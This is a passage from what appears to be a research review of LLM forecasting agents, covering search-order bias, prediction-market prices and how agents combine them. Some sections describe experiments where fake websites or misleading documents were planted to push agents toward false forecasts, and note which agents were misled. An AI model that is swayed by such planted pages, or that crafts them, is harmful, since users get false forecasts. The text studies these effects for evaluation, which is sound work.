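On this reading, the result is compatible with the small effect of rank that Zhu and colleagues found. Agents may use list order mainly to break ties, and rely on it less when they have other grounds for a decision. A forecasting agent that stops after one search and two pages is more likely to lack those grounds and so rely on order.

In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 made similar errors for different reasons when the wrong name came first. Sol weighed the two documents badly. It nearly always opened a document with the right name, but still gave the wrong one in 69% of those runs. Opus 5 usually answered without opening such a document, so its fault was not searching far enough. It never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs where it did open one. The typical document was only 17 or 18 words long, so both models had less information than an agent would have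 on the real web.

### How an early claim changes the search

In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. This reduced accuracy by 42.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The suggestion changed what Sol searched for. The suggested name appeared in 68% of its queries, up from 15% when the user made no suggestion. Its searches returned at least one document supporting the correct answer in 34.5% of runs, down from 75.5%. In the 66 runs where Sol opened such a document, it never gave the user's wrong answer.

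The search tool matched keywords, which probably exaggerates the effect of putting a name in the query. Still, a forecasting agent could have the same problem. The agent researching the Nigerian strike may have had it when it repeatedly searched for an "indefinite" strike.

Earlier unproductive work can also make an agent less likely to abandon a failing approach. Xiao and Yu tested nine models with a record of ten earlier steps that had led to a dead end, and with an equally long record of irrelevant steps. With the dead-end record, seven models were 4 to 17 percentage points less likely to change direction, Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected.

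Zhu and colleagues varied when misleading documents arrived and found that the last ones had the most influence, whereas the results above suggest that early pages have too much. Reports endorsed the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the documents arrived with the first search, 44.2% when they arrived in the middle of the research, and 85.5% when they arrived at the end of the last list of search results, just before the agent wrote its report.

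A likely reason is that an agent that reads a false claim early can still find evidence against it or drop it from its notes, but has no such chance with a claim it finds in its last search. An agent that looks for late news just before giving a probability may therefore be more likely to be misled by that last page than by the first one it read.

### When the user supplies the page

Few planted-page experiments involve actual forecasts. *FutureX* includes five, run in July 2025 on four commercial research agents. The questions were who would win the 2026 NBA championship, who would finish second in New York's mayoral election, who would win the 2026 Formula 1 title, when a ceasefire would break down, and who would win an esports tournament. A fake website supported an unlikely answer to each question.

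The fake site misled the research agents from OpenAI, ByteDance and Alibaba in all five cases, even though they had also read other pages. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not misled and did not cite the site.

In every case the user's message linked to the page, described it as breaking news, and asked the agent to look for more information before making its prediction. Because the agents did not find the site through search, the test does not measure the effect of search rank or how often agents find such pages by themselves. An agent also has some reason to take a page seriously when its user recommends it.

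The researchers did not run a version in which the agent found the same page by searching, so we cannot separate its trust in the user from its trust in the page. Xiao and Yu's experiment shows that a user's suggestion alone can mislead some models, even without a supporting page. In ScamWorld, too, agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request. The researchers could also make more than one attempt at each question, so five cases out of five is not a success rate.

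Better evidence was available for at least one of the forecasts. The fake site about the mayoral election favoured Jim Walden, who then had the lowest odds of the candidates on Polymarket. An agent that checked the market and trusted it would have had a strong reason to doubt the site.

The researchers suggest that Gemini may draw on Google's information about websites, which could help it identify a new or unreliable one. Later results for Gemini Deep Research are consistent with this. When Zhu and colleagues gave it misleading documents directly, its reports endorsed the false conclusion in 8% of cases if the documents came from obscure sources, but in 54% if they carried the names of prestigious institutions. Gemini's resistance to unknown websites may therefore do little to protect it from false pages that carry a respected name.

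### When added news makes a forecast worse

Accurate news can also mislead a forecaster. Karkar and Chopra found that news extracts helped four models with finance questions but did not help in every subject. The table shows the four models' average accuracy on 25 questions per subject, with and without the extracts.

| Subject | Correct without news (%) | Correct with news (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
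| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| All subjects | 64 | 62 |

Only GPT-5's overall accuracy rose, from 62.7% to 66.0%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment questions fell the most, from 68% to 40%. Each question counts for four percentage points of a model's score in a subject, and all the models answered the same questions, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

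Accuracy is a safer measure here than the paper's Brier scores, some of which cannot come from consistent probabilities. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model says Yes only when its probability is at least 50%, and No only when it is at most 50%, a correct answer adds no more than 0.25 to the total and a wrong one no more than 1. The worst possible average is then

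0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The model may sometimes have given its confidence in No when the formula required the probability of Yes. The finding that news helped with finance questions does not depend on the Brier scores, since all four models also became more accurate on those questions.

Karkar and Chopra read the models' explanations and identified three kinds of error that the news seemed to introduce. One, which they call rumour overweighting, occurred when a model had to predict whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model correctly answered No with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines from April and May that said tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it answered Yes with a confidence of 0.65. The headlines described only a possible increase, but the tariff had to be in force by the deadline for Yes to be correct.

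The paper attributes the wrong forecast about the S&P 500 to recency bias, meaning that the latest headlines outweighed longer-term patterns. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. It did not compare recent news with older news or change the order of the extracts, and the paper does not report how often each error occurred. The recent headlines may have had so much influence because they were the only outside evidence the model received. The models also could not search to check, for example, whether the government had actually raised the tariff.

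The remaining error, called definition drift, came from a question about whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications then, and correctly answered Yes. The news search returned extracts about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and is easier to find online. The extracts may well have been accurate, but they led the model to take the question as being about the show. It reasoned that registration for the show opens months before March, and answered No.

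## Do agents find and use prediction markets?

An agent that finds a news page of doubtful reliability can check it against a prediction market price, if one exists. It has to think to look for a market, find a contract that matches its question, and weight the price appropriately in its forecast. Researchers know more about how agents weight prices than about whether they look for them, because most experiments either give the agent a price or prevent it from finding one.

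Some tests give agents market prices as part of the task. The agents in *Prediction Arena* (2026) trade on prediction markets, and roughly every 15 to 45 minutes each one receives current prices, settlement rules and a record of its own positions. On Polymarket they can also search the exchange for other contracts. But an agent assigned to trade doesn't have to find out whether its questions have markets, so its searches don't show whether it would look for one if a user simply asked about a hantavirus pandemic.

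Other researchers offer a tool for looking up market prices and let the agent decide whether to use it. This comes closer to testing whether agents look for markets on their own, although the tool's presence is a strong hint. The cleanest test would be to give an agent a question and ordinary web search, without mentioning markets, and count how often it opens a market page.

### Why many tests hide the price

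*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) compares a small open model, trained to research Polymarket questions, with four commercial models. When the agents had tools for looking up the market price, all of them moved their forecasts towards it. The researchers hid the price in their main comparison because two agents that both see a price of 10% and answer 10% get the same score, even if only one could have reached that number by itself. They also warn that hiding the price from only some agents could reverse a ranking, because losing it reduced each model's accuracy by several times the gain from training.

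Alur and colleagues add that a good score achieved using the market price is weak evidence of how well an agent would do on questions that have no market, including many that matter to governments and companies.

Researchers who test agents on past events have a practical reason to block prediction-market sites, since a market's page usually shows the outcome once the event is over. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that updates a probability and a short summary of the evidence after each step. Its prompt includes the market price from the forecast date, but the agent cannot open polymarket.com. If it tries, it gets an error message meant to discourage it from trying again.

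In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) pose 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, block 14 prediction-market domains, and tell agents not to use prediction-market probabilities. An agent that opens no market pages in this test may be following instructions, so the benchmark cannot show whether it would otherwise have looked for a market.

Wang and colleagues matched 54 of their questions to Polymarket contracts and compared the market's forecasts with those that agents made without a prediction market. They scored forecasts as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without search, all eight main models scored below the market, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With search, six of them scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. The researchers suggest that searching lets an agent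 gather the same public information that traders had used.

An agent that researches well may therefore lose little by not finding the market, at least on questions like these. But there were only 54 questions, and some of the markets were very small. Of the 33 that the researchers took directly from Polymarket, half had total trading of about $10,400 or less, so their prices may have been easier to match than those of busy markets.

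Blocking market sites also doesn't remove every price, because news articles on other domains quote them, as the magazine article on hantavirus did with its 5% figure. The program that screens pages for Wang and colleagues checks only whether a page predates the forecast. An agent could therefore obey the block and still read an old price in a newspaper, although it has instructions not to use the figure.

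### Betting odds at the 2026 World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count of how often agents consult a market. Four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. They searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. They also explained their reasoning and listed their main sources.

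Claude Opus 4.8 cited betting odds or a market in all of its forecasts, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5) in 92%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12%. They differed this much even though they received the same prompt and chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches.

The high rates do not prove that Claude and ChatGPT would look for a market unprompted. The prompt asked for a bet, and anyone deciding on a bet needs to know the odds. Bookmakers also cover every World Cup match, and match previews often print their odds, so an agent can come across them without looking. A question about whether a country will ratify a treaty does not hint that the agent should check the odds, and any odds would be harder to find.

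Gemini's low rate is just as hard to interpret. Ding and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning for keywords, so they measured what an agent mentioned rather than which pages it opened. Gemini's probabilities still followed the odds closely (a correlation of about 0.97). It may have read the odds without mentioning them, relied on previews whose writers had read them, or reached similar conclusions from the strength of the teams. The researchers have published each agent's list of sources, so someone could count the bookmakers' pages in each list. That would be better evidence than keywords, although an agent also chooses which sources to list.

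The study compares the agents' accuracy with that of the odds using Brier scores, which add the squared errors for all three possible results. A forecaster who gives each result a one-third probability scores 0.667.

| Forecaster | Group stage, 72 matches | Knockout stage, 32 matches | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.489 | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| Grok | 0.491 | 0.425 | 0.471 |
| ChatGPT | 0.493 | 0.429 | 0.473 |
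| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.485 | 0.477 | 0.483 |
| Betting odds | 0.486 | 0.431 | 0.469 |

No agent did better than the odds over the whole tournament, but three scored within 0.005 of them and did very slightly better in the knockout stage. Gemini, which seldom mentioned the odds, was narrowly the best of all in the group stage and clearly the worst in the knockout stage. Thirty-two matches are too few to tell whether neglecting the odds caused its poor knockout results.

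The comparison also slightly favors the agents, because the odds were mostly opening prices from a single bookmaker, and an agent that searched the day before a match could have found newer ones. An agent that copied the latest odds might have beaten the opening odds without any forecasting skill.

Ding and colleagues report that Claude cited the market every time but placed 58% of its bets on something other than the favourite, and they conclude that it "sees the price and overrides it". Claude's probabilities suggest that it may have disagreed with the market less than this implies. An agent that agrees with the market almost completely can still have good reason to bet on the underdog. Suppose the odds imply a 60% chance for the favourite and 15% for the underdog, while the agent believes 58% and 17%. Ignoring the bookmaker's margin, a winning $1 bet on the underdog returns 1/0.15 = $6.67,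 so the agent expects to get back 0.17 × 6.67 = $1.13. A winning $1 bet on the favourite returns $1.67, so the agent expects to get back only 0.58 × 1.67 = $0.97.

Claude's forecasts had the Brier score closest to that of the odds, so it probably gave the odds a lot of weight. Its mistake, if it made one, was to trust its small remaining disagreements with them. Its bets against the favourite lost 24% of the money staked, but it made only about 42 of them, and bets on unlikely results can lose many times in a row by chance.

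### A search that never reached the market

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of how often forecasting agents open prediction-market pages when nobody has mentioned markets or betting. Individual traces do exist. In one published by Afifi and colleagues, the agent could have looked up the market price at any time but never did.

The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, and the agent could use information up to June 11. The agent first estimated 15%, citing Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran. Its searches used phrases such as "Trump 2024 campaign Iran policy" and returned old articles, and its estimate fell to 8%. It then found an Al Jazeera report from April 2026 that the two governments were negotiating a new agreement, and raised its estimate to 75%. After reading a summary of the article,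 it noticed that the talks were going through intermediaries, while the question's rules required Trump to be present in person, so it lowered its final estimate to 20%.

The market price was 11%, and no meeting took place. The agent's squared error was 0.04, compared with about 0.01 for the price. Checking the market would have been most useful when the agent's estimate reached 75%. Traders also knew about the negotiations, so a price of 11% would have been a strong sign that the agent had overlooked something, in this case the rule about who had to attend.

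This was the small model that Afifi and colleagues had trained with the price tools hidden, so it could not have learned during that training that looking up a price helps. The trace shows that an agent can ignore a better source it could easily have used, as the agents in the token-launch test ignored DefiLlama, but a single example can't show how common that is.

### When the price is in the prompt

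Alur and colleagues tested how much a prediction market's price helps by forecasting the same questions with and without it. They used the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, and blocked the main market sites so that an agent had the price only if they supplied it.

| Forecaster | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
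| Agent with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| The price alone | – | 0.096 |

Putting the market price in the prompt improved the score of the model that could not search from 0.116 to 0.103, which is 42% of the improvement that search brought. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by repeating it. The model moved towards the price but gave too much weight to its own estimate. According to Alur and colleagues, the best overall system in ForecastBench's original paper had the same fault. It received the market prices and scored 0.109.

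If the prices were the true probabilities, the difference between 0.103 and 0.096 would correspond to a typical gap of √0.007, or about 8 percentage points, between the model's forecasts and the prices. Models tend to hedge towards 50%, which may account for part of that gap. With only 76 questions, some of the difference could also be luck.

When the agent that could search was given the market price, it moved away from that price and scored 0.075, clearly better than the price alone. Alur and colleagues checked whether the agent had benefited from pages that accidentally revealed the outcome, and found that such leaks made hardly any difference to the scores. So an agent should depart from a market price when its research has turned up relevant information, and otherwise stay close to it.

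A harder test used 322 busier markets, all on politics, economics or technology. The researchers made forecasts at five dates in each market's life, for a total of 1,610. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against 0.126 for the full forecasting system. The researchers then calculated which weighted average of the two would have scored best, testing it each time on a forecast they had left out of the calculation. It gave the market about two thirds of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

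The system was less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts still improved accuracy because their errors differed. An agent that finds a market should therefore not necessarily stop researching. It should make its own estimate and combine it with the market's, giving its own less weight. The right weight is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47.

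On the ForecastBench market questions, the same method gave the system 87% of the weight, and the combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system's own 0.075. The searching agent that had already received the price also scored 0.075. If both calculations used the same forecasts, the system already had the price, which would help explain why adding it again did not improve the score.

### The cost of losing the price

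The agents in *Do Your Own Research* relied on the market much more heavily. The test used 265 Polymarket questions priced between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, so that traders did not already consider the outcomes nearly certain. With price tools available, the agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market price. The best agent was slightly more accurate than the market, and the worst was much less accurate, even though it could have looked up the price. The scores alone don't show whether the worst agent failed to call the tool or saw the price and chose a different forecast.

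When the researchers removed the price tools, the Brier scores of the four commercial models rose by 0.055 to 0.075, and those of the small model rose by about 0.04, both before and after training. The two best agents without the price were the trained model, at 0.254, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. On these questions, the market price was clearly informative, but the agents' own research did not help them beat that baseline.

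The searching agent of Alur and colleagues scored only 0.010 worse without the market price, but their questions were easier, as the market's score of 0.096 shows. The agents also differed greatly in how much research they could do. In *Do Your Own Research*, each had at most three web searches per question, and strict filters removed pages that might reveal the outcome. On the Iran question, two of Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing, the filter rejected the Wikipedia page it tried to open, and it answered 35%. An agent with unrestricted web access would probably lose less accuracy without the market price.

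Together, the two results suggest that a market price most helps agents that find little other information. Those agents may also be the least likely to find the market, because finding either one depends on searching well.

Even agents that search well can end up far from the market price if they don't see it. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested a system that could not see prices on 1,750 questions from live markets that were still open when they scored the forecasts. Search reduced the average squared gap between forecast and price from 0.091 to 0.052, which means the typical gap fell from about 30 percentage points to about 23, still a large difference. On the 64 questions that had been resolved by then, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but the sample was too small to say which was better.

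A market's price history could in principle help an agent decide how much to trust the current price. For example, the agent could distinguish a market that has stayed at 10% for two months from one that fell to 10% from 60% yesterday. Murphy gave the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster a tool that returned up to 60 days of past prices for Polymarket and Manifold questions. The tool did not seem to add anything beyond web search, though Murphy reports no figures for this comparison. Murphy suggests that the model may not know how to interpret the data.

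Another possible explanation is that past prices added little to the current price, which the agent already had in its prompt. If the current price reflects everything that traders know, even an expert would gain little from past prices. A price history could still help in a market where few people trade and one large bet can move the price, but a test would have to look at such markets separately.

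When given the current market price and web search, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster did at least as well as the market. On 200 market questions from ForecastBench, its Brier score was about 0.026, compared with 0.034 for the price alone. Murphy's statistical test could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

### Combining a price with the agent's own estimate

Suppose an agent finds a market price of 0.10 after its own research has led it to 0.35. A simple weighted average is one way to combine them. Another common method averages the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds in favour of the event:

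log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

With a weight w on the market, the rule is

combined log-odds = w × (market's log-odds) + (1 − w) × (agent's log-odds)

The market's 0.10 has log-odds of ln(0.10/0.90) ≈ −2.197, and the agent's 0.35 has log-odds of ln(0.35/0.65) ≈ −0.619. If the market gets a weight of 0.8, the result is

0.8 × (−2.197) + 0.2 × (−0.619) ≈ −1.882

To turn this back into a probability, the agent calculates

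1 / (1 + e^1.882) ≈ 0.132

or about 0.13. A simple average with the same weights gives 0.15.

| Weight on the market | Log-odds average | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.197 | 0.225 |
| 0.67 | 0.158 | 0.183 |
| 0.80 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 0.90 | 0.115 | 0.125 |

If the market is right and the true chance is 0.10, the combined forecast of 0.132 adds only about 0.001 to the agent's expected Brier score, while keeping the agent's own forecast of 0.35 would add 0.0625. If the agent is right and the true chance is 0.35, adopting the market's forecast would add 0.0625, and the combined forecast would add about 0.047. A weight of 0.8 on the market therefore protects well against the agent's errors, but it also gives up most of the benefit when the agent has found something that traders missed.

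The choice of averaging method matters more when a price is close to 0 or 1. If the market is at 0.01 and the agent is at 0.20, the same weights give 0.019 by log-odds averaging and 0.048 by simple averaging, which is almost five times the market price. Log-odds averaging stays closer to an extreme market price because it treats the step from 1% to 2%, which doubles the odds, as a large change.

It also stays closer to a confident agent, which can be a problem when the agent is wrong. If an agent with only a fifth of the weight wrongly puts the chance at 0.001 and the market price is 0.10, the combined forecast would be 0.04. A forecast of exactly zero would make the combined forecast zero, whatever the market price. Murphy limits this risk by raising any submitted forecast below 0.02 to 0.02 and lowering any above 0.98 to 0.98.

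Traders and agents mostly read the same news, so adding the market's and the agent's log-odds instead of averaging them would count that news twice. If their evidence were independent, the agent could start from even odds and add the two log-odds. Since both forecasts put the event at less than even odds, the result would be a probability of about 0.056, lower than either forecast.

The agent should also make its own estimate before it looks at the price. If it sees a price of 0.10 and then estimates 0.20, its estimate already partly reflects the price, so averaging the two gives the market more weight than intended. Looking up the price last avoids this, but the agent then can't use the price as a warning during its research.

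The weight need not be the same for every question. Murphy describes a rule that runs the agent several times and relies on the price more when the runs disagree. The agent's share of the weight is

α = Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²)

where K is the number of runs, σ² is the variance between them, and τ² is a measure of how far the right answer tends to lie from the market price, with both variances in log-odds. With five runs and τ² = 0.25, the agent gets half the weight if σ² is 1.25 but only a fifth if σ² is 5. The reasoning is that an agent whose answer depends heavily on which pages it happened to find has not learned much.

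Murphy tried a simplified version of this rule on ForecastBench, and it worked best with no extra weight on the price. Each run's prompt already included the price, so the forecasts probably reflected it about as much as was useful.

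## When does a prediction market deserve an agent's trust?

Prices on the big exchanges are hard to beat on average, but an agent still has to judge whether a particular price is reliable. An agent that reads a market price and gives a different forecast has therefore not necessarily made a mistake.

A prediction market's price can be worth trusting because traders can profit by correcting it. This works only if enough traders can tell when the price is wrong, are able to trade, and stand to make enough money to bother. The rules must also be clear enough that traders are betting on the event and not on how the exchange will interpret it. For an agent to rely on the price, the contract must cover the same event as the agent's question.

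### What it costs to correct a price

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi market from May 2025 on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3%. The cheapest Yes contract cost 32 cents and the cheapest No contract 72 cents. Anyone who accepted an offer also paid a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars, where P is the price, or about 1.5 cents on the Yes contract and 1.4 cents on the No. Buying Yes was therefore worthwhile only for traders who put the chance above 33.5%, and buying No only for those who put it below 26.6%. Traders with estimates in between could post their own offers and wait, but had no reason to accept either existing one, so an agent's forecast of 30% is consistent with these prices.

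Kalshi displayed the price of the last trade, 28 cents, as a 28% chance. One person buying a single contract at 32 cents would have raised the displayed chance to 32%.

A wrong price can also persist because traders earn little by correcting it. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* gives an example from late November 2020, weeks after Donald Trump had lost the presidential election. Contracts on Trump winning by at least 280 electoral votes still cost up to 9 cents, although no pending lawsuits could have produced that result. At 9 cents, someone betting against that outcome had to put up 91 cents to earn 9.

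### Biases that an average can hide

Dickerson and colleagues found that prices match outcomes on average, but some groups of contracts show large errors. Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts in their last ten days and found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Ignoring fees, a 60% loss on 5-cent contracts means the event happened about 2% of the time. Prices above 50 cents were slightly too low. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias.

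The error also varies with the subject and the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate a slope b in the relation

log-odds of the event = b × log-odds of the price

leaving out a small correction for prices that are too high or too low overall. A slope of 1 means that prices need no adjustment. For Kalshi's political contracts about a week before they closed, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a probability of about 83%. For weather contracts in their last hour it was 0.69, and the same price corresponded to about 64%.

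An agent should be careful about applying such corrections, because Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in the slopes is noise, and millions of trades on one election share a single outcome. The slopes are better evidence that a price of 70 cents is imprecise than that the true probability is 83%.

### When the best-informed person hardly trades

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. Final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the events happened, an overstatement of 4.4 points. The overstatement was 9.4 points in markets with final prices between 20% and 80%. In markets that other people created about outside events, it was 0.9 points overall.

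The opening price was nearly always the default 50%, so it was not the source of the optimism. During the first day, other traders lowered prices on outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen. They lowered prices on people's own goals by only 0.8 points, but when the question named something unwelcome, such as falling ill, they lowered the price by 6.4 points.

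In markets about their own creators, much of the price correction came late and from the creator, whose trades accounted for 38% of the total movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% in markets about outside events.

A correction fitted to earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, so an agent cannot fix these prices by subtracting a few points. The correction helped little because the main fault was that prices did not distinguish the people who would succeed from those who would not. To tell them apart, the agent would need information about each person.

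Few users will ask an agent about a stranger's thesis, but they may ask whether a chief executive will resign, which also depends on what one person knows. The choice of a pope depends on what a somewhat larger group knows. InGame notes that Robert Prevost drew little attention in the markets before his election in 2025. One surprise does not prove that the price was wrong, but the cardinals who knew most were shut in the conclave and could not trade on what they knew.

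### The dispute over the 2024 election

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign. They reported that 93% of markets on the exchange PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

These figures are not directly comparable. According to a revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?*, the 93% is for the eve of the election, while the other two are averages over all active political markets. The exchanges also listed different questions. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a certain word, were the least accurate and most common on Polymarket. After Clinton and Huang adjusted for this difference, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer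 differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still the most accurate.

Kalshi rejected the study. Its head of media relations, Jack Such, said in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the method "completely misunderstands prediction markets" and that calibration is the right measure. Such has a point about hit rates, because a low one may only mean that the questions were hard. If every favourite stood at 67% and the prices were perfectly calibrated, the favourites would win 67% of the time. But calibration alone is not enough, because well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative.

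Clinton replied that accuracy was not the main point. Prices for the same presidential contract differed between exchanges, and their daily changes were largely unrelated, which suggests that traders were reacting to one another more than to political news. On 62 of the last 65 days, the Trump and Harris prices did not add up to a dollar. Trading costs can explain small gaps, but not why the gaps became more common as the election approached.

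Other evidence favours the large exchanges. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compares nine betting platforms during the same election and attributes nearly 85% of price discovery to Polymarket and Betfair, meaning that new information tended to reach their prices first. For economic data, Fortune (2026) reports on research that found Kalshi's errors on inflation and unemployment were almost the same as those of Bloomberg's consensus forecast.

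Kalshi has since published its own figures. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Results were weaker for markets on sports and on words that politicians might say. The 0.02 score is low partly because many outcomes are nearly certain just before a market closes.

### Thin markets and large bets

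In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of only $8,000 each. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week of December 2021, but cases did pass that number after the Omicron variant arrived.

Prediction markets with more money in them are not reliably more accurate. The same article, whose author runs FutureSearch, analyses 5,703 resolved markets that might be useful to someone other than gamblers. Among these, higher trading volume was associated with higher accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Clinton and Huang found no link between trading activity and accuracy after controlling for question type. High volume may come from a few rich traders, or from many people who find the subject entertaining.

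Thin markets are easier to distort. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders and less volume. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a rich trader with a mistaken belief, who moved the price roughly in proportion to their share of the market's money. The price recovered, but more slowly when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn. In their model, a trader keeps part of the old belief at each step and takes the rest from new information. A trader who keeps 30% each time still has 9% of an old error after two steps, compared with 81% for a trader who keeps 90%.

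A large bet can move a market's price without being manipulation. Before the 2024 election, a French trader known as Théo bet $42 million on Republican victories through four Polymarket accounts. Trump won, so the bets pushed the price towards the actual result. An agent that saw the price before the vote could not have told whether it reflected one trader's error or better information.

### Early and late in a market's life

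Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested when language models can compete with a market. They took 150 Kalshi markets, 30 each on politics, sports, economics, science and technology, and finance. Ten models forecast every market at five dates between its opening and its close, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models never saw the price. Lee and colleagues scored them with

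skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

so that a positive number means the model beat the market. The table shows five of the ten models, using search.

| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
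| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened. Only Claude did so a quarter of the way through, and none did later. Early prices may reflect only a few trades, so a model could find public information that traders have not yet used.

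The ratio makes the late results look worse than they are. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.20 at the start and 0.03 at the end. Claude's scores would then be about 0.167 and 0.055, so it would beat the market by 0.033 at the start and trail it by 0.025 at the end.

An agent can also use the price itself to judge when to trust the market. When the price was within ten points of 50%, seven of the ten models beat the market, led by Claude with a skill of +0.301. When it was above 90% or below 10%, all ten did worse than the market. When Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 points, it beat the market in 81% of the 68 cases where the price was near 50%, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where traders were nearly certain. A large disagreement with a market whose traders are nearly certain is therefore more often a sign that the agent has missed something.

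Search improved every model's overall score but lowered scores in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. It helped all ten models on sports and economics but hurt seven on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search (−0.005) but fell well behind with it (−0.484). Noisy or conflicting pages may have caused these declines, but the experiment did not test this.

Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their five forecasts about each market aren't independent, because they share one outcome. A page that slipped past the date filter and revealed the result would also make the models look better than they are, most of all at the start of a market. Such leaks can't fully explain the models' early advantage, because GPT-5.2 beat the opening price without searching.

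### Agents that nearly copy the price

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) let agents see the price. Five agents made about 350 forecasts each on busy Polymarket contracts between January and April 2026. The researchers' Alpha Score is the market's Brier score minus the agent's, so an agent that copies the price scores exactly zero. They also split each Brier score into three parts:

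Brier score ≈ uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.25 for everyone. A lower calibration error is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not, and higher is better.

| Forecaster | Alpha Score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 | 0.0107 | 0.0653 |
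| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 | 0.0123 | 0.0635 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 | 0.0051 | 0.0587 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 | 0.0086 | 0.0585 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.0077 | 0.0063 | 0.0477 |
| Market price | 0 | 0.0079 | 0.0581 |

Gemini had the best calibration, and Claude and GPT-5.2 separated outcomes better than the market did. None of these three leads is statistically significant. Detecting a true advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

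Grok and GLM followed the price closely, according to their traces, but scored worse than if they had copied it. If an agent forecasts the price plus a random error unrelated to the outcome, its expected Brier score rises by the variance of that error. Errors of about 9 percentage points (√0.0077) would produce GLM's result, and errors of about 4 points would produce Grok's. An agent with no information of its own should therefore report the price exactly.

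Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that both trackers failed because of low resolution, but their figures support this only for GLM. GLM was better calibrated than the market, which shows that an agent can be well calibrated without adding anything to a price.

### How a weaker forecaster can still help

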